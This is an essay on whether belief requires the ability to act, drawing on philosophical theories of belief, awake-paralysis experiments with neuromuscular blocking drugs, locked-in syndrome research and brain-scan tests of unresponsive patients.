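# Belief without action: paralysis, locked-in syndrome and imagined thinkers who never act

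## What belief has to do with action

To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not one is thinking of it at the moment. A woman looks out of her window and comes to believe that it is raining. Because she believes this and wants to stay dry, she takes an umbrella. Many philosophers think that believing it is raining is, at least in part, being ready to act on it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theorists treat beliefs as a single category because of their role in producing intentional action.

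Opponents of this view point to thinkers who cannot act. Some are real, such as paralysed volunteers, patients who have lost the use of nearly all their muscles, and people who could barely move from birth. Others are imagined beings who think but never act. The extreme case is the inert thinker, a real or imagined being that thinks but has no motor output (muscle movement controlled by the brain, including speech and eye movement). If an inert thinker can believe that it is raining, then philosophers who hold that belief requires a connection to action must either weaken that requirement or explain how a being that never moves can meet it.

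### Behaviourism and dispositions

Logical behaviourists, who were most influential in the mid-twentieth century, held that every statement about a mind means the same as some statement about dispositions to behave. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. On their account, "she believes that it is raining" means something like "if she goes out, she will take an umbrella". In *Doxastic Dispositions*, Niall Paterson (2018) states an exact version of the view, which he calls simple behaviourism. It holds that for each proposition there is one particular behavioural disposition, and that a person believes the proposition if and only if she has that disposition. He defines behaviour as any movement that the person controls and that an observer could in principle see. An inert thinker has no behaviour in this sense, but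 whether she has dispositions to behave is a harder question, because a disposition can last for years without being exercised.

The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price examined the dispositional analysis of belief at length in *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his Gifford Lectures, which he gave in 1960. He compared belief to the elasticity of a rubber band, which is elastic if it would spring back when stretched, even if nobody ever stretches it. Unlike the band's elasticity, some beliefs are very brief. A motorist may believe for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, then see that it was a mirage. Price found an early version of the analysis in Alexander Bain, nearly a century before, and took his main statement of it from R. B. Braithwaite, who wrote in the 1930s that to believe a proposition is to be ready to act as if it were true. Gilbert Ryle, in a passage that Paterson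 quotes, described someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. Such a person skates warily, warns other skaters and shudders, but also keeps imagining possible disasters, which a motionless person could do too.

### Why no belief predicts behaviour by itself

Almost any behaviour is compatible with almost any belief, given a suitable desire. A woman who believes that it is raining may still leave her umbrella in the hall because she likes getting wet. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pressed this kind of objection against behaviourism in 1957. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Gene, who expects rain but enjoys singing in it. Price described a man who says that coal gas and air explode when mixed, then walks into a cellar that smells of gas and lights a match. He seems not to believe what he says, until one learns that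 he wanted the insurance money. Desires also depend on beliefs to produce action, since a woman who wants to stay dry will not fetch an umbrella unless she also thinks that it is raining and that umbrellas keep off water.

The behaviourist can revise the definition to say that the believer takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella works. But this adds a desire and a second belief, which behaviourists had promised to define in terms of behaviour alone. Price found the same circularity in a different example. A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one because he takes it for a mushroom. He fails to act on his belief because he does not believe that it is relevant, so "acting as if p were true" presupposes beliefs about relevance.

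Price's solution drew on Frank Ramsey. On this version of the theory, a person who believes something has added it to her stock of premises and is ready to use it in practical reasoning, the sort that ends in "let me therefore do x". Price thought that this removed the circularity. It also means that belief doesn't require the body to move, because a person can reason from "it is raining" to "let me take the umbrella" whether or not her arm then moves.

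Functionalists went further. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what typically causes it and what it typically causes, including other mental states. Since belief and desire produce behaviour only in combination, functionalists define them in combination. David Lewis showed in 1972 how to do this without a circle, by a technique that he also took from Ramsey. One writes down everything the theory holds about the states in question, then replaces each mental word with a variable. For the umbrella, a toy version would be:

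∃x ∃y (rain on the window tends to cause x, and a past soaking tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause umbrella-taking)

The symbol ∃x means "there is some state x such that". No mental words remain in the formula, yet it identifies both the belief (x) and the desire (y), and neither has to be defined before the other. A serious version would have very many clauses, linking the belief in rain to other beliefs, hopes about the weekend, and so on.

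Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that behaviourism requires only that a system would produce the right output for each input, while functionalism also requires internal states that cause one another in the right ways. For a functionalist, two beings could behave alike in every circumstance and still differ in what they want or believe. This makes functionalism stricter than behaviourism about a thinker's internal states, but it may be more lenient about behaviour, since so much of the pattern that defines a mental state is internal.

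Eric Schwitzgebel's *Belief*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes four causal relations that many philosophers consider characteristic of belief. Reflecting on premises one accepts tends to produce belief in what follows from them. Looking at a red shirt in good light tends to produce the belief that it is red. The belief that an action would bring about a desired result tends, together with the desire, to produce an intention to perform the action. And a belief tends to produce an assertion when the conditions favour sincere speech. Only assertion needs muscles, and the other three effects occur within the person. A woman who could not lift her hand might therefore still intend to take an umbrella, though it is less clear whether she could go on intending to take it once she knew that she could not move.

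### Stalnaker's paired definitions

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker calls belief and desire "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent". Later writers often quote his definitions of the two, as Jason Stanley does in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. On Stalnaker's account, a person desires something if she is ready to do whatever would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is ready to do whatever would tend to satisfy her desires if that thing and her other beliefs were true. For example, a woman who believes it is raining is ready to take her umbrella if she wants to stay dry and to leave it if she does not.

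Stalnaker's account of belief involves causes as well as readiness to act. A belief that it is raining is a state that, when all goes well, a person is in only if it is raining and because it is raining. The state indicates rain much as a tree's rings indicate its age. Tree rings are not beliefs, however, and Stalnaker writes that an indicating state is a belief because of its "connection, through desire, with action". An inert thinker could also have states that indicate rain, so his account raises the question of whether anything in her makes those states beliefs rather than just indicators.

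### Interpretation, and representations in the head

Interpretationism is the view that a being has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is best explained by ascribing them. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Physics could in principle predict the path of the woman's hand, but nobody can do the calculation. The prediction is easy if we ascribe to her a belief in rain and a desire to stay dry. Dennett holds that having a belief is nothing more than behaving in patterns that such ascriptions capture. As Simon Goldstein and Levinstein put the view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them.

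Interpretationism seems to have more difficulty with an inert thinker than the other theories do. A body that never moves fits every set of beliefs equally well, so an interpreter has no evidence for choosing among them. Davidson's version could still allow such a thinker to have beliefs, because it covers beings that are only *disposed* to produce behaviour one could interpret. The interpretationist then needs to explain what it means for someone who cannot move to have that disposition.

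Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is a representation in the head, something like a stored sentence or map. They count a representation as a belief only if it is available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Dretske takes beliefs to be "poised to guide behavior", in Schwitzgebel's phrase. Goldstein and Levinstein judge that nearly every theory of belief and desire combines internal representations with dispositions to act in some proportion. A thinker who never acts is therefore a problem for other theorists as well as for the few remaining behaviourists.

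### Belief as a conscious episode

Most philosophers before the twentieth century would have found the inert thinker unremarkable. They accepted what Price called the occurrence analysis, on which believing is primarily something that happens in consciousness. John Locke and John Henry Newman took it to be an act of assent, while David Hume took it to be the force or vividness of an idea. Occurrence theorists knew that people keep their beliefs while asleep. Price himself had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC without constantly thinking about it. On his account of their view, such a standing belief is a disposition to have conscious episodes of believing whenever the question comes to mind, which a person can have without being able to move.

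Price did not return to the occurrence analysis, but he thought that its rivals had trouble with what he called purely theoretical beliefs. He believed, on the authority of geologists, that a land bridge once joined Britain to the Continent, and he had never had occasion to act on this belief. A defender of dispositions can reply that Price would have acted on it if he had gone looking for fossils off Dover. Price accepted that such a belief could exist on the dispositional analysis, but he objected that nobody, including the believer, could then find out that he had it, whereas people are in fact quite sure that they hold many such beliefs.

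In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Declan Smithies argues that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to feel convinced, which is a modern view related to the older one. He considers Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse, yet feels no anxiety and has no inclination to call the police. Smithies argues that Karl is irrational, both for holding the conviction without evidence and for failing to be moved by it. He concludes that Karl's conviction is a belief, even though it lacks a belief's usual effects, because people judge only beliefs by these standards. That last claim is the weak point. A functionalist could say that Karl deserves criticism because his conviction falls short of being a belief when it ought to be one.

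In any case, Karl is not much like an inert thinker. He can telephone the police, but his conviction doesn't motivate him to. The inert thinker's conviction that it is raining may make her wish for an umbrella, worry about the washing and plan a route under the shop awnings, even though she cannot act on it. One could therefore deny that Karl believes and still grant that she does. The same distinction applies to the view in Schwitzgebel (2017), *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, that intellectual endorsement is not enough and a full believer must also "walk the walk". This standard has obvious appeal when applied to people who endorse equal respect for the working poor and then treat them with contempt, but much less when applied to people who are unable to act.

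### Evidence, acquisition and constitution

Philosophers who connect belief with action may be making any of three claims, and a case that refutes one can leave the others standing.

The mildest claim is that action is *evidence* of belief. A neighbour who sees the umbrella can infer that its owner thinks it is raining. This evidence is fallible, as the man in the cellar shows, but hardly anyone doubts that it is evidence. An inert thinker cannot refute the mild claim, because she only deprives other people of one way to find out what she believes. Her case is a problem for the view that action is the *only* evidence, since she would then have no way to learn her own opinions.

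A different claim is that a creature must act in order to *acquire* beliefs, perhaps because it learns what things are like by moving round them, handling them and making mistakes. Somebody who loses all movement at forty is not a counterexample, because she acquired most of her beliefs before then. A counterexample would have to be a creature that had never acted, or at least had not acted while the beliefs in question were forming.

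The claim most at stake in the arguments over inert thinkers is the constitutive claim that action is part of what belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) raises the question of whether being ready to act as though something is the case amounts to believing it or is only an outward sign of the belief. Whether an inert thinker refutes the constitutive claim depends on what the claim requires. Nobody takes it to require movement at every moment, since sleepers would then believe nothing. If it requires a readiness to move, showing that someone believes and does not move is not enough to refute it. One must also show that the readiness is gone and not merely masked, meaning still present but prevented from showing itself, like the fragility of a glass packed in foam. If the claim requires only a readiness to act in some way, it may be satisfied by mental action,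 which is done deliberately in thought alone. An inert thinker may be capable of a good deal of mental action, such as imagining a movement or shifting attention.

Schwitzgebel describes a group of "liberal" dispositionalists, including Price in his later work, who loosen the requirement further. They count dispositions to feel surprise, draw conclusions privately and say things silently to oneself. This lets them credit a recently paralysed person with beliefs without specifying what she would do if she recovered. However, such a theory loses what had made behaviourism attractive, an explanation of belief in non-mental terms.

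### What a history of acting can mean

A philosopher can accept that an inert thinker is not ready to move and still tie the thinker's beliefs to action by appealing to the past. Functionalists can do this because they define a belief as a state that typically leads to action. They have to specify in whom and when it typically does so, and Lewis allowed the answer to refer to the population the thinker belongs to. The past matters even more in teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on what it, or the mechanism that makes it, was selected or trained to do.

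The phrase "a history of acting" covers four different things:

- The thinker has acted. A woman who carried umbrellas for forty years before she lost all movement has this history.
- The thinker was able to act, whether or not she did. Someone who grew up in a desert and never needed an umbrella could have picked one up.
- The thinker descends from creatures that acted. A person who has never moved at all may still have inherited a brain shaped by natural selection in ancestors who ran for shelter.
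- The results of the thinker's own outputs have shaped it. A forecasting program that adjusts its settings after every wrong forecast has a history of this sort, without muscles or ancestors.

A person can have a history of action without being ready to act now. The woman's forty years of using umbrellas could explain how she came to have her beliefs about rain, so they matter to a defender of the acquisition claim, but they do not by themselves make her ready to act today. Her past is irrelevant to someone who holds that belief consists in present readiness. For a defender of teleosemantics, it may settle what her states are about, even if she never moves again.

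A text-only language model takes in and produces only text, and has no body or tools. Could such a model believe that it is raining? If so, would that be because of what it is ready to do now, or because of a history of acting in one of these four senses?

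## Volunteers paralysed while awake

Since the 1940s, a few dozen healthy people have let researchers use a drug to paralyse them completely while they were conscious. Until the drug wore off, they could not speak, breathe, blink or move their eyes. They were temporarily inert thinkers, and afterwards they could describe the experience.

To move a finger, the brain sends a command down the spinal cord and along a nerve. Where the nerve meets the muscle, it releases acetylcholine, a chemical that acts on receptors in the muscle and makes it contract. Curare, a plant extract that hunters in Central and South America have long used, blocks these receptors, and anaesthetists now use synthetic drugs that act at the same place. A person given one of these drugs can still decide to move a finger, and the command still leaves her brain, but the muscle doesn't respond. She can still see, hear and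 feel pain.

### From Smith to the present

In the 1940s doctors disagreed about whether curare made patients unconscious or only made them look unconscious. Some operated on patients given curare but no sedative. To settle this, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues inject him with d-tubocurarine, a purified form of curare, on 10 January 1946. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, a 2022 podcast episode by physicians, gives the timeline. The injection began at 2.11 pm, and by 2.20 Smith could not speak, though he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2.26 he was still signalling correct answers to questions. His colleagues gave him more of the drug, watched his remaining movements fail, and put a breathing tube into his windpipe at 2.45. Six minutes later they gave him an antidote, and by 6 pm he felt weak but otherwise normal.

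Smith and his colleagues published the result in 1947. Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011) write in *Visual experiences during paralysis* that the drug had not affected his memory or thinking. Smith remembered the afternoon vividly thirty years later, above all the feeling that he was drowning before the tube went in.

Later researchers had a better check on whether the paralysis was complete. They stimulated a nerve electrically and recorded whether its muscle responded. *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (Gandevia, Killian and colleagues, 1993) describes using this test on the diaphragm and a foot muscle of three subjects paralysed with atracurium. The subjects rated their breathlessness on a ten-point scale as carbon dioxide built up. *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular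 block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) had already shown that people feel the urge to breathe even when no breathing muscle can contract. Three members of that group, Topulos, Lansing and Banzett, reported in a 1993 paper on the experience of total paralysis that it did not impair consciousness, sensation, memory or the ability to think.

Whitham and colleagues cite Smith, Gandevia and Topulos as evidence that planned paralysis is pleasant if the subject gets enough air, but not everyone has found it so. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, from Higher Plane of Anesthesia, describes a 2015 experiment in which ten anaesthesia providers received succinylcholine and then rocuronium. An inflated cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm so that the volunteers could answer questions with hand signals. Schuller, Voss and Barry later published the volunteers' accounts in *Awake Total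 Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (2024). Succinylcholine made the body feel profoundly heavy, while rocuronium felt like lying comfortably at rest. Many of the volunteers were anxious, and one said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die".

Some patients go through this by accident, when the paralysing drug works and the anaesthetic does not. According to *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder*, a trial protocol, between 0.1 and 0.2% of surgical patients later remember being paralysed. Among survivors who were ventilated and given paralysing drugs in emergency departments, the estimate is 3.3 to 7.4%. *Higher Plane of Anesthesia* quotes a physician who felt the cool iodine on her abdomen before her own operation and "realized I had sensation and was going to feel the surgery". She had not expected to be awake, so she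 formed this belief while completely unable to move.

An observer could easily have missed that the volunteers were awake, even with a brain monitor. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* compared recordings of the brain's electrical activity from six volunteers in different states. Most of the measures that researchers use to detect awareness failed when the volunteers were awake and paralysed. The best wrongly classed 7% of the recorded segments as unaware, and the worst misclassed all of them. One likely reason is that scalp electrodes also pick up electricity from muscles, so a monitor may partly be tracking muscle tone. Paralysis destroys nearly all the usual evidence of belief, but it doesn't follow that the beliefs have gone.

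### Trying to look

The vision experiments show most clearly what survives paralysis. Whitham and colleagues gave six adults 20 mg of cisatracurium each. About five minutes later, a foot muscle had stopped responding to nerve stimulation, and electrodes detected no muscle activity around the eyes for the rest of the session. The investigators held the subjects' eyelids open with a soft probe. All six said their vision seemed normal, apart from some fading in one subject and some blurring in another whose contact lenses had slipped.

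With the lights on, the investigators asked each subject to look back and forth between two people standing at the edges of her view. The subjects' eyes stayed still, but four of the six felt they saw whichever face they were trying to look at as clearly as if they were looking straight at it. This clarity was probably an illusion, since one subject who tried to read a printed sentence could make out only a few words in the middle. When the room was dark except for a single point of light in front of them, four subjects saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look. Three could steer it at will and used it to draw circles, triangles and a spiral. Signatures were too difficult because the light overshot.

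Neither the light nor their eyes had moved. Whitham and colleagues infer that the brain uses a copy of its command to the eye muscles to work out where things are. In 1976, John Stevens and colleagues had found a similar but less clear effect using curare. Their one fully paralysed subject, in a well-lit room, described the scene as displaced when he tried to look aside, but he did not see it move and was not sure that the experience was visual. Matin found that a lit room looked normal to partially paralysed subjects, while a lone light in darkness seemed to sink to the floor.

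These results also bear on the previous section's question of whether a woman could go on intending to do something once she knew that she could not move. Whitham's subjects knew that they were paralysed, but they still understood a request, tried to carry it out, noticed what happened and described it after they had recovered. Trying to look left may fall short of intending to, since one can try without expecting to succeed. But trying is close to intending, and the subjects' attempts are enough to show that the drug blocks only the last step from belief to movement.

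### Noë and Aizawa on perception

Philosophers have used paralysis mainly to argue about perception. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, defends the enactive approach, which holds that perceiving is "a way of acting". A perceiver understands, without thinking, how her movements change what reaches her senses. For example, things look larger and sound louder as she walks towards them. Noë holds that this practical knowledge is part of perceiving. As evidence he cites people who put on goggles that swap left and right. Light reaches their eyes in perfect focus, yet at first what they see is chaotic, and trucks seem to bend and houses seem to topple. Noë calls this experiential blindness and attributes it to the loss of the usual link between movement and sensation.

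Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, objects that if perceiving is bodily action, people who cannot act should not perceive. He points to Topulos's volunteers and to surgical patients who woke up paralysed. Noë had considered paralysis, but Aizawa complains that he equated it with quadriplegia. People with quadriplegia can usually still move their eyes and head, but a neuromuscular block stops those movements too.

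The objection succeeds against the claim that a person must move to perceive, because Whitham's six subjects could see while paralysed. Small movements of the ventilated head, or of the faces and the light, probably kept the image from fading, but the subjects did not make those movements themselves.

Noë denies ever making the claim. Aizawa quotes a passage in which Noë writes that what an experience is like depends on tacitly knowing how movements would change what reaches the senses, and that a person can know this while keeping still. Noë's collaborator Kevin O'Regan compares the perceiver to an explorer, who is still an explorer while asleep in a tent. Aizawa finds passages in Noë that support each reading, but accepts that Noë has argued at most length for the weaker one, that a perceiver only needs to have the skill.

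An enactivist can argue that the skill survives paralysis, because it is still true of the paralysed subject that *if* her eyes moved left, the scene would slide to the right. Noë says the goggles disrupt vision by changing what happens when the wearer turns her head, and a paralysed person who tries to turn her head gets no change at all. But the enactivist can answer that the goggles make the wearer's expectations false, while the drug only prevents the subject from testing hers. Whitham and colleagues suggest how this knowledge could produce the moving light. A subject who tries to look left expects the light to slide right. When it stays in the centre of her view, she takes it to have moved left. By the same reasoning, the whole scene should appear to move in a lit room, but only one subject in six saw that. An enactivist could reply that a full, stationary scene outweighs the expectation,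 which is close to how Whitham and colleagues explain the difference.

On this defence, the relevant skill can remain intact in someone with no working muscles, so it is hard to see what makes it *bodily*, except that she acquired it by moving. *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (Prinz, 2006) holds that action affects vision causally but is not part of what vision is. Prinz reads Noë as saying that the mental processes that enable us to act are components of the ones that enable us to perceive. If so, shutting down the former should cause experiential blindness. The drugs do not test this prediction, because they shut down muscles and leave those mental processes running. The volunteers' experience is therefore compatible with both Prinz's view and the weaker version of Noë's. Deciding between them would require a perceiver who had lost the capacity to issue motor commands, or who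 had never learned what movement does.

### The umbrella under paralysis

Suppose the woman with the umbrella volunteers for one of these experiments. While she is paralysed, she sees rain running down the laboratory window. An hour later, when the drug has worn off, she picks up her umbrella on the way out without looking at the window again.

The obvious explanation is that she has believed it was raining since she saw the rain. Someone who thinks belief requires the present power to act would have to say that she only stored some information, which became a belief when her muscles recovered. But she learned nothing about the weather when they recovered. On this view, she would also have stopped believing that she had a sister when the drug took effect, and started again when it wore off. A dispositionalist can avoid this result in two ways.

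One is to say that the drug masks her readiness to take the umbrella without removing it, as foam packing masks the fragility of a glass. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives a framework for this reply. In his view, one can expect a person to show a disposition only when all else is equal. A man who believes that there is beer in his fridge is disposed to say so if he hears the question, if he has not decided to lie, and if he is physically able to answer. Physical incapacity is among the standard excuses, so a failure to act that results from it does not count against the belief. For the woman, compare:

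- If she wants to stay dry and is about to go out, she will take her umbrella.
- If she wants to stay dry, is about to go out *and her muscles respond to her brain*, she will take her umbrella.

While she is paralysed, the first conditional is false, read strictly, and the second is true. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether to include such conditions in the disposition or to say that a person can have the simpler disposition without showing it.

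The drug is inside the woman, whereas the foam is outside the glass, so one could object that the drug may change her in the way that toughening changes a glass, which then loses its fragility. The drug does take away her ability to lift an umbrella, but it changes nothing in her that has to do with rain. Once the receptors are free again, she will take the umbrella without needing new information or a new desire.

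A more serious worry is that failures to act are too easy to excuse by adding conditions. Even a stone would take an umbrella if it had muscles, a brain and a dislike of getting wet. Schwitzgebel considers a rule that would excuse a failure when it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances and the person otherwise fits the pattern, but he concludes that it adds little, because it restates what people already mean by "all else being equal". Deciding that paralysis merely excuses the woman therefore depends partly on other grounds for thinking she believes it is raining. The experiments provide some of these grounds, since paralysed people follow instructions and remember what they saw.

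The other reply, which does not depend on masking, uses Schwitzgebel's account of belief. On this account, to believe something is to match, closely enough, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Some are dispositions to behave, such as fetching the umbrella or saying that it is raining. Others are dispositions to have conscious experiences. The woman would say "it's raining" silently to herself, and she would be surprised to learn that the water came from a window cleaner's hose. The rest are what he calls cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that her washing is getting wet and wanting to be home. None of these is necessary. The drug affects only the behaviour, so the paralysed woman can still be surprised or worry about her washing.

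If one rejects the masking reply, however, she still lacks much of the cluster. For Schwitzgebel, how close the match must be depends on the context and on the judgement of whoever ascribes the belief, so a strict judge could call her an in-between case. Combining the replies avoids this, because her feelings and inferences fit the belief and paralysis excuses the missing behaviour. It is hard to think of a reason to deny that she believes it is raining, other than a prior commitment to behaviourism.

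### What these experiments leave untested

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who had regained the power to speak, and they might in principle have misremembered or made up some of their thoughts. The 2015 volunteers could answer at the time, but only because each had one working hand, so they were not completely paralysed.

All the volunteers had also spent a lifetime acting. They had handled umbrellas, learned from their mistakes and inherited their brains from ancestors who moved about. Belief may depend on one of these histories, but the volunteers had all of them, so their cases cannot show which one matters or whether any does. Nor do their cases refute the claim that a creature must act to *acquire* beliefs. The physician on the operating table formed a new belief while she was paralysed, but she already knew what iodine and surgery were. People who could barely move from birth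 are a better test.

The paralysis was brief, too. Whitham's subjects were awake again, with their muscles working, about 40 minutes after the drugs that ended the experiment. The volunteers expected to recover, so they could make plans for the evening and intend to carry them out. These experiments don't show whether a person goes on planning, or even thinking, after months of total paralysis with no prospect of recovery, and some researchers are pessimistic about that.

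## Locked-in syndrome and unresponsive patients who answer through brain scans

Locked-in syndrome leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually able only to blink and move their eyes vertically. Unlike the paralysed volunteers, most never regain more than a little movement. *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) mentions a French patient who had lived with the syndrome for 29 years. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the syndrome is rare in Norway, where hospitals must refer every case to one national unit. In 2021 the unit's registry listed 51 people in a population of 5.5 million.

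### The lesion in the pons

The pons is the middle part of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Two bundles of fibres pass through the front of it. The corticospinal tract carries commands from the cortex to the muscles of the limbs and trunk, and the corticobulbar tract carries them to the muscles of the face, tongue and throat. A stroke that destroys the front of the pons on both sides cuts both tracts, and the person can no longer speak or move her limbs. Such a stroke is usually caused by a blocked basilar artery or a haemorrhage. The command stops in the brainstem, whereas in the drug experiments it got as far as the muscle.

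UMass Medical School's *Expert Note Case 4* explains why some eye movement survives. Looking left or right requires signals from the frontal lobe to reach the lower pons, and the lesion blocks them. The pathway for looking up and down lies entirely in the forebrain and midbrain, above the damage. DITKI's *Brainstem › Syndromes* gives a similar explanation for why blinking survives. A nerve from the midbrain lifts the eyelid, and the lid falls when that nerve relaxes. Squeezing the eye shut requires a different nerve, which the lesion disables. The midbrain also contains structures that keep a person awake, so the patient is alert, and she can still see, hear and feel.

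Neurologists divide locked-in syndrome into three forms. In the classical form, patients can only blink and move their eyes vertically. Those with the incomplete form have some other voluntary movement, and those with the total form cannot move even their eyes. Many patients regain a little movement with time. Among 95 patients in a French survey that Gosseries and colleagues cite, 92% had recovered some head movement and 65% a small movement in an arm, hand or finger.

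### A blink is an action

Kaufmann, Holz and Kübler (2013), in *Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use*, describe a 46-year-old Italian woman who had been locked in for seven years. To help her spell, a companion reads out the numbers of four groups of letters, and she lifts her eyes at the group she wants. The companion then reads out that group's letters, and she chooses one in the same way. On a scale from the worst time of her life to the best, she chose the worst. She explained, "I depend on others and I do not see a solution".

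That is a sincere assertion of a belief about her future, made with her eye muscles. Someone in her position who believed that it was raining could not fetch an umbrella but could ask for one. The classical syndrome therefore leaves some motor output, though very little, so opponents of the constitutive claim, that action is part of what belief is, can't use it as a direct counterexample.

Locked-in syndrome counts against the claim that belief requires a wide range of bodily skills. One movement and a code are enough to express any belief that a person can put into words. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor, dictated a book by blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.

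People also blink without meaning to, so not every blink is an action. *Distinguishing intentional from nonintentional actions through eeg and kinematic markers* describes a way to tell deliberate blinks from spontaneous ones by combining recordings of brain activity with measurements of the movement. In a test on three patients with brain injuries, one of them locked in, the method classified 12 of 14 sessions correctly. In the other two, it classified spontaneous blinks as deliberate.

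Doctors can also make the opposite error and mistake a deliberate movement for a reflex. In a survey of 44 locked-in patients, diagnosis took an average of 78 days from the injury, and more than four years in several cases. In 55% of cases a relative was the first to notice that the patient was conscious, and in 23% it was the physician. Julia Tavalaro, who had a brain haemorrhage in 1966, spent six years in a New York institution where the staff called her "the vegetable". Then her family saw her try to smile at a dirty joke, and a speech therapist taught her to spell with her eyes.

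### Testing cognition through eye codes

Psychologists have adapted standard tests so that patients can answer them with their eyes. Schnakers, Majerus, Van Eeckhout and colleagues (2004), in *Neuropsychological testing in the locked-in syndrome*, gave such tests to five people who had been locked in for three to six years, and to ten healthy people who also had to answer by eye. One test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person works out a sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the tester then changes the rule without warning. To do well, the person has to form a belief about the rule and give it up when the evidence contradicts it. The patients scored in the normal range on most measures.

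Gosseries and colleagues report results from the same set of tests for six patients and 40 healthy adults of similar age and education. The groups did not differ significantly in attention, short-term memory, language or executive functioning (planning and switching between tasks), but with only six patients, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate deficit. In later testing of ten long-term survivors, all had normal verbal intelligence, but five did poorly on at least one test. Three of those five had further damage in the cortex or the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The other two showed only weakness or fatigue on one or two tasks.

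Rousseaux and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of persisting cognitive impairment in a case series*, gave 19 short tests to nine locked-in patients, 16 healthy people and seven people with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes. The locked-in patients had significant trouble with complex sentences, mental arithmetic, problem solving, recognising sounds and remembering spatial information after a delay. Four of the nine did poorly on at least three tests, though the people with frontal or temporal damage did worse.

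Researchers disagree about what causes these problems. If the cause is damage outside the pons, losing movement may do little harm to thinking. Rousseaux and colleagues could not link the deficits to any particular site of damage. Voity and colleagues add that years of isolation, little stimulation and depression could also impair memory and attention. Whatever the cause, a person who struggles with mental arithmetic can still believe that it is raining. As a group, the nine patients had no significant trouble saying where they were or what the date was.

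### Hands and faces

Two more specific deficits matter more to philosophers, because they concern things people may understand partly by moving. In *Selective motor imagery defect in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Conson, Sacco and colleagues (2008) gave patients a version of a task in which people see a picture of a hand turned at some angle and say whether it is a left or right hand. Healthy people are thought to solve it by imagining their own hand turning to match the picture. The patients did very badly, but were as good as healthy people at mentally rotating abstract three-dimensional objects.

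The other deficit is in recognising negative emotions in faces. In *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome*, Pistoia, Conson and colleagues (2010) showed pictures of faces to patients who could not voluntarily move their own faces. The patients often confused one negative emotion with another, but they recognised happiness and surprise accurately, and their emotional responses to complex scenes were adequate. Pistoia and colleagues concluded that people recognise emotions partly by simulating the expressions they see, and that locked-in patients have lost some of this ability.

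If that is right, some concepts depend on movement, or at least movement helps people apply them. But the lesion that stops movement can also damage connections in the pons between the cortex and the cerebellum, which helps to predict the results of movements. Conson and colleagues suspected that this damage explained the trouble with hands. If so, a person who lost all movement in some other way might not have the deficit.

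Pistoia, Cornia and colleagues (2016), in *Disembodied Mind*, compared brain scans of 11 patients, taken about nine months after the injury, with those of 44 healthy people. Several regions of the patients' cortex were smaller, including parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that researchers associate with understanding other people's actions. Not moving, the severed connections or both could have caused this. Nobody tested whether these 11 patients had trouble with hands or faces.

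Results from other groups also make the link between concepts and movement look weaker. *Performing the hand laterality judgement task does not necessarily require motor imagery* points out that some people seem to solve the hand task by mentally rotating the picture. This makes the patients' failure harder to interpret, since they could mentally rotate other objects well. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* presents evidence from people with facial paralysis that people can recognise expressions efficiently without simulating them. The title of *Neurosurgical lesions to sensorimotor cortex do not impair action verb processing* indicates that people can lose tissue in the regions that control movement and still understand words for actions.

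Even on the reading most favourable to the link, the deficits affect how accurate some beliefs are, not whether the patients have beliefs. A man who mistakes a frightened face for an angry one has a false belief about the face, but he may still know what fear is and when people feel it.

### Imagining tennis

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness. Doctors have long called this the vegetative state. *From unresponsive wakefulness to minimally conscious PLUS and functional locked-in syndromes* (2011) reports that a European task force proposed a more neutral name, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. These patients do not answer by blinking, so doctors need a different test to find out whether any of them are conscious.

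Adrian Owen and colleagues described a brain-scan test for awareness in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006). Their patient was a 23-year-old woman who had shown no sign of awareness in the five months since a road accident. They put her in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and asked her sometimes to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through her house. When they asked her to imagine tennis, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. When they asked her to imagine her house, activity rose in regions that people use to find their way around. Healthy volunteers produced the same two patterns.

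Daniel Greenberg objected that the word "tennis" might have set off the brain activity without any decision by the patient. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity had lasted the full 30 seconds until they told her to rest, much longer than one would expect from just hearing a word.

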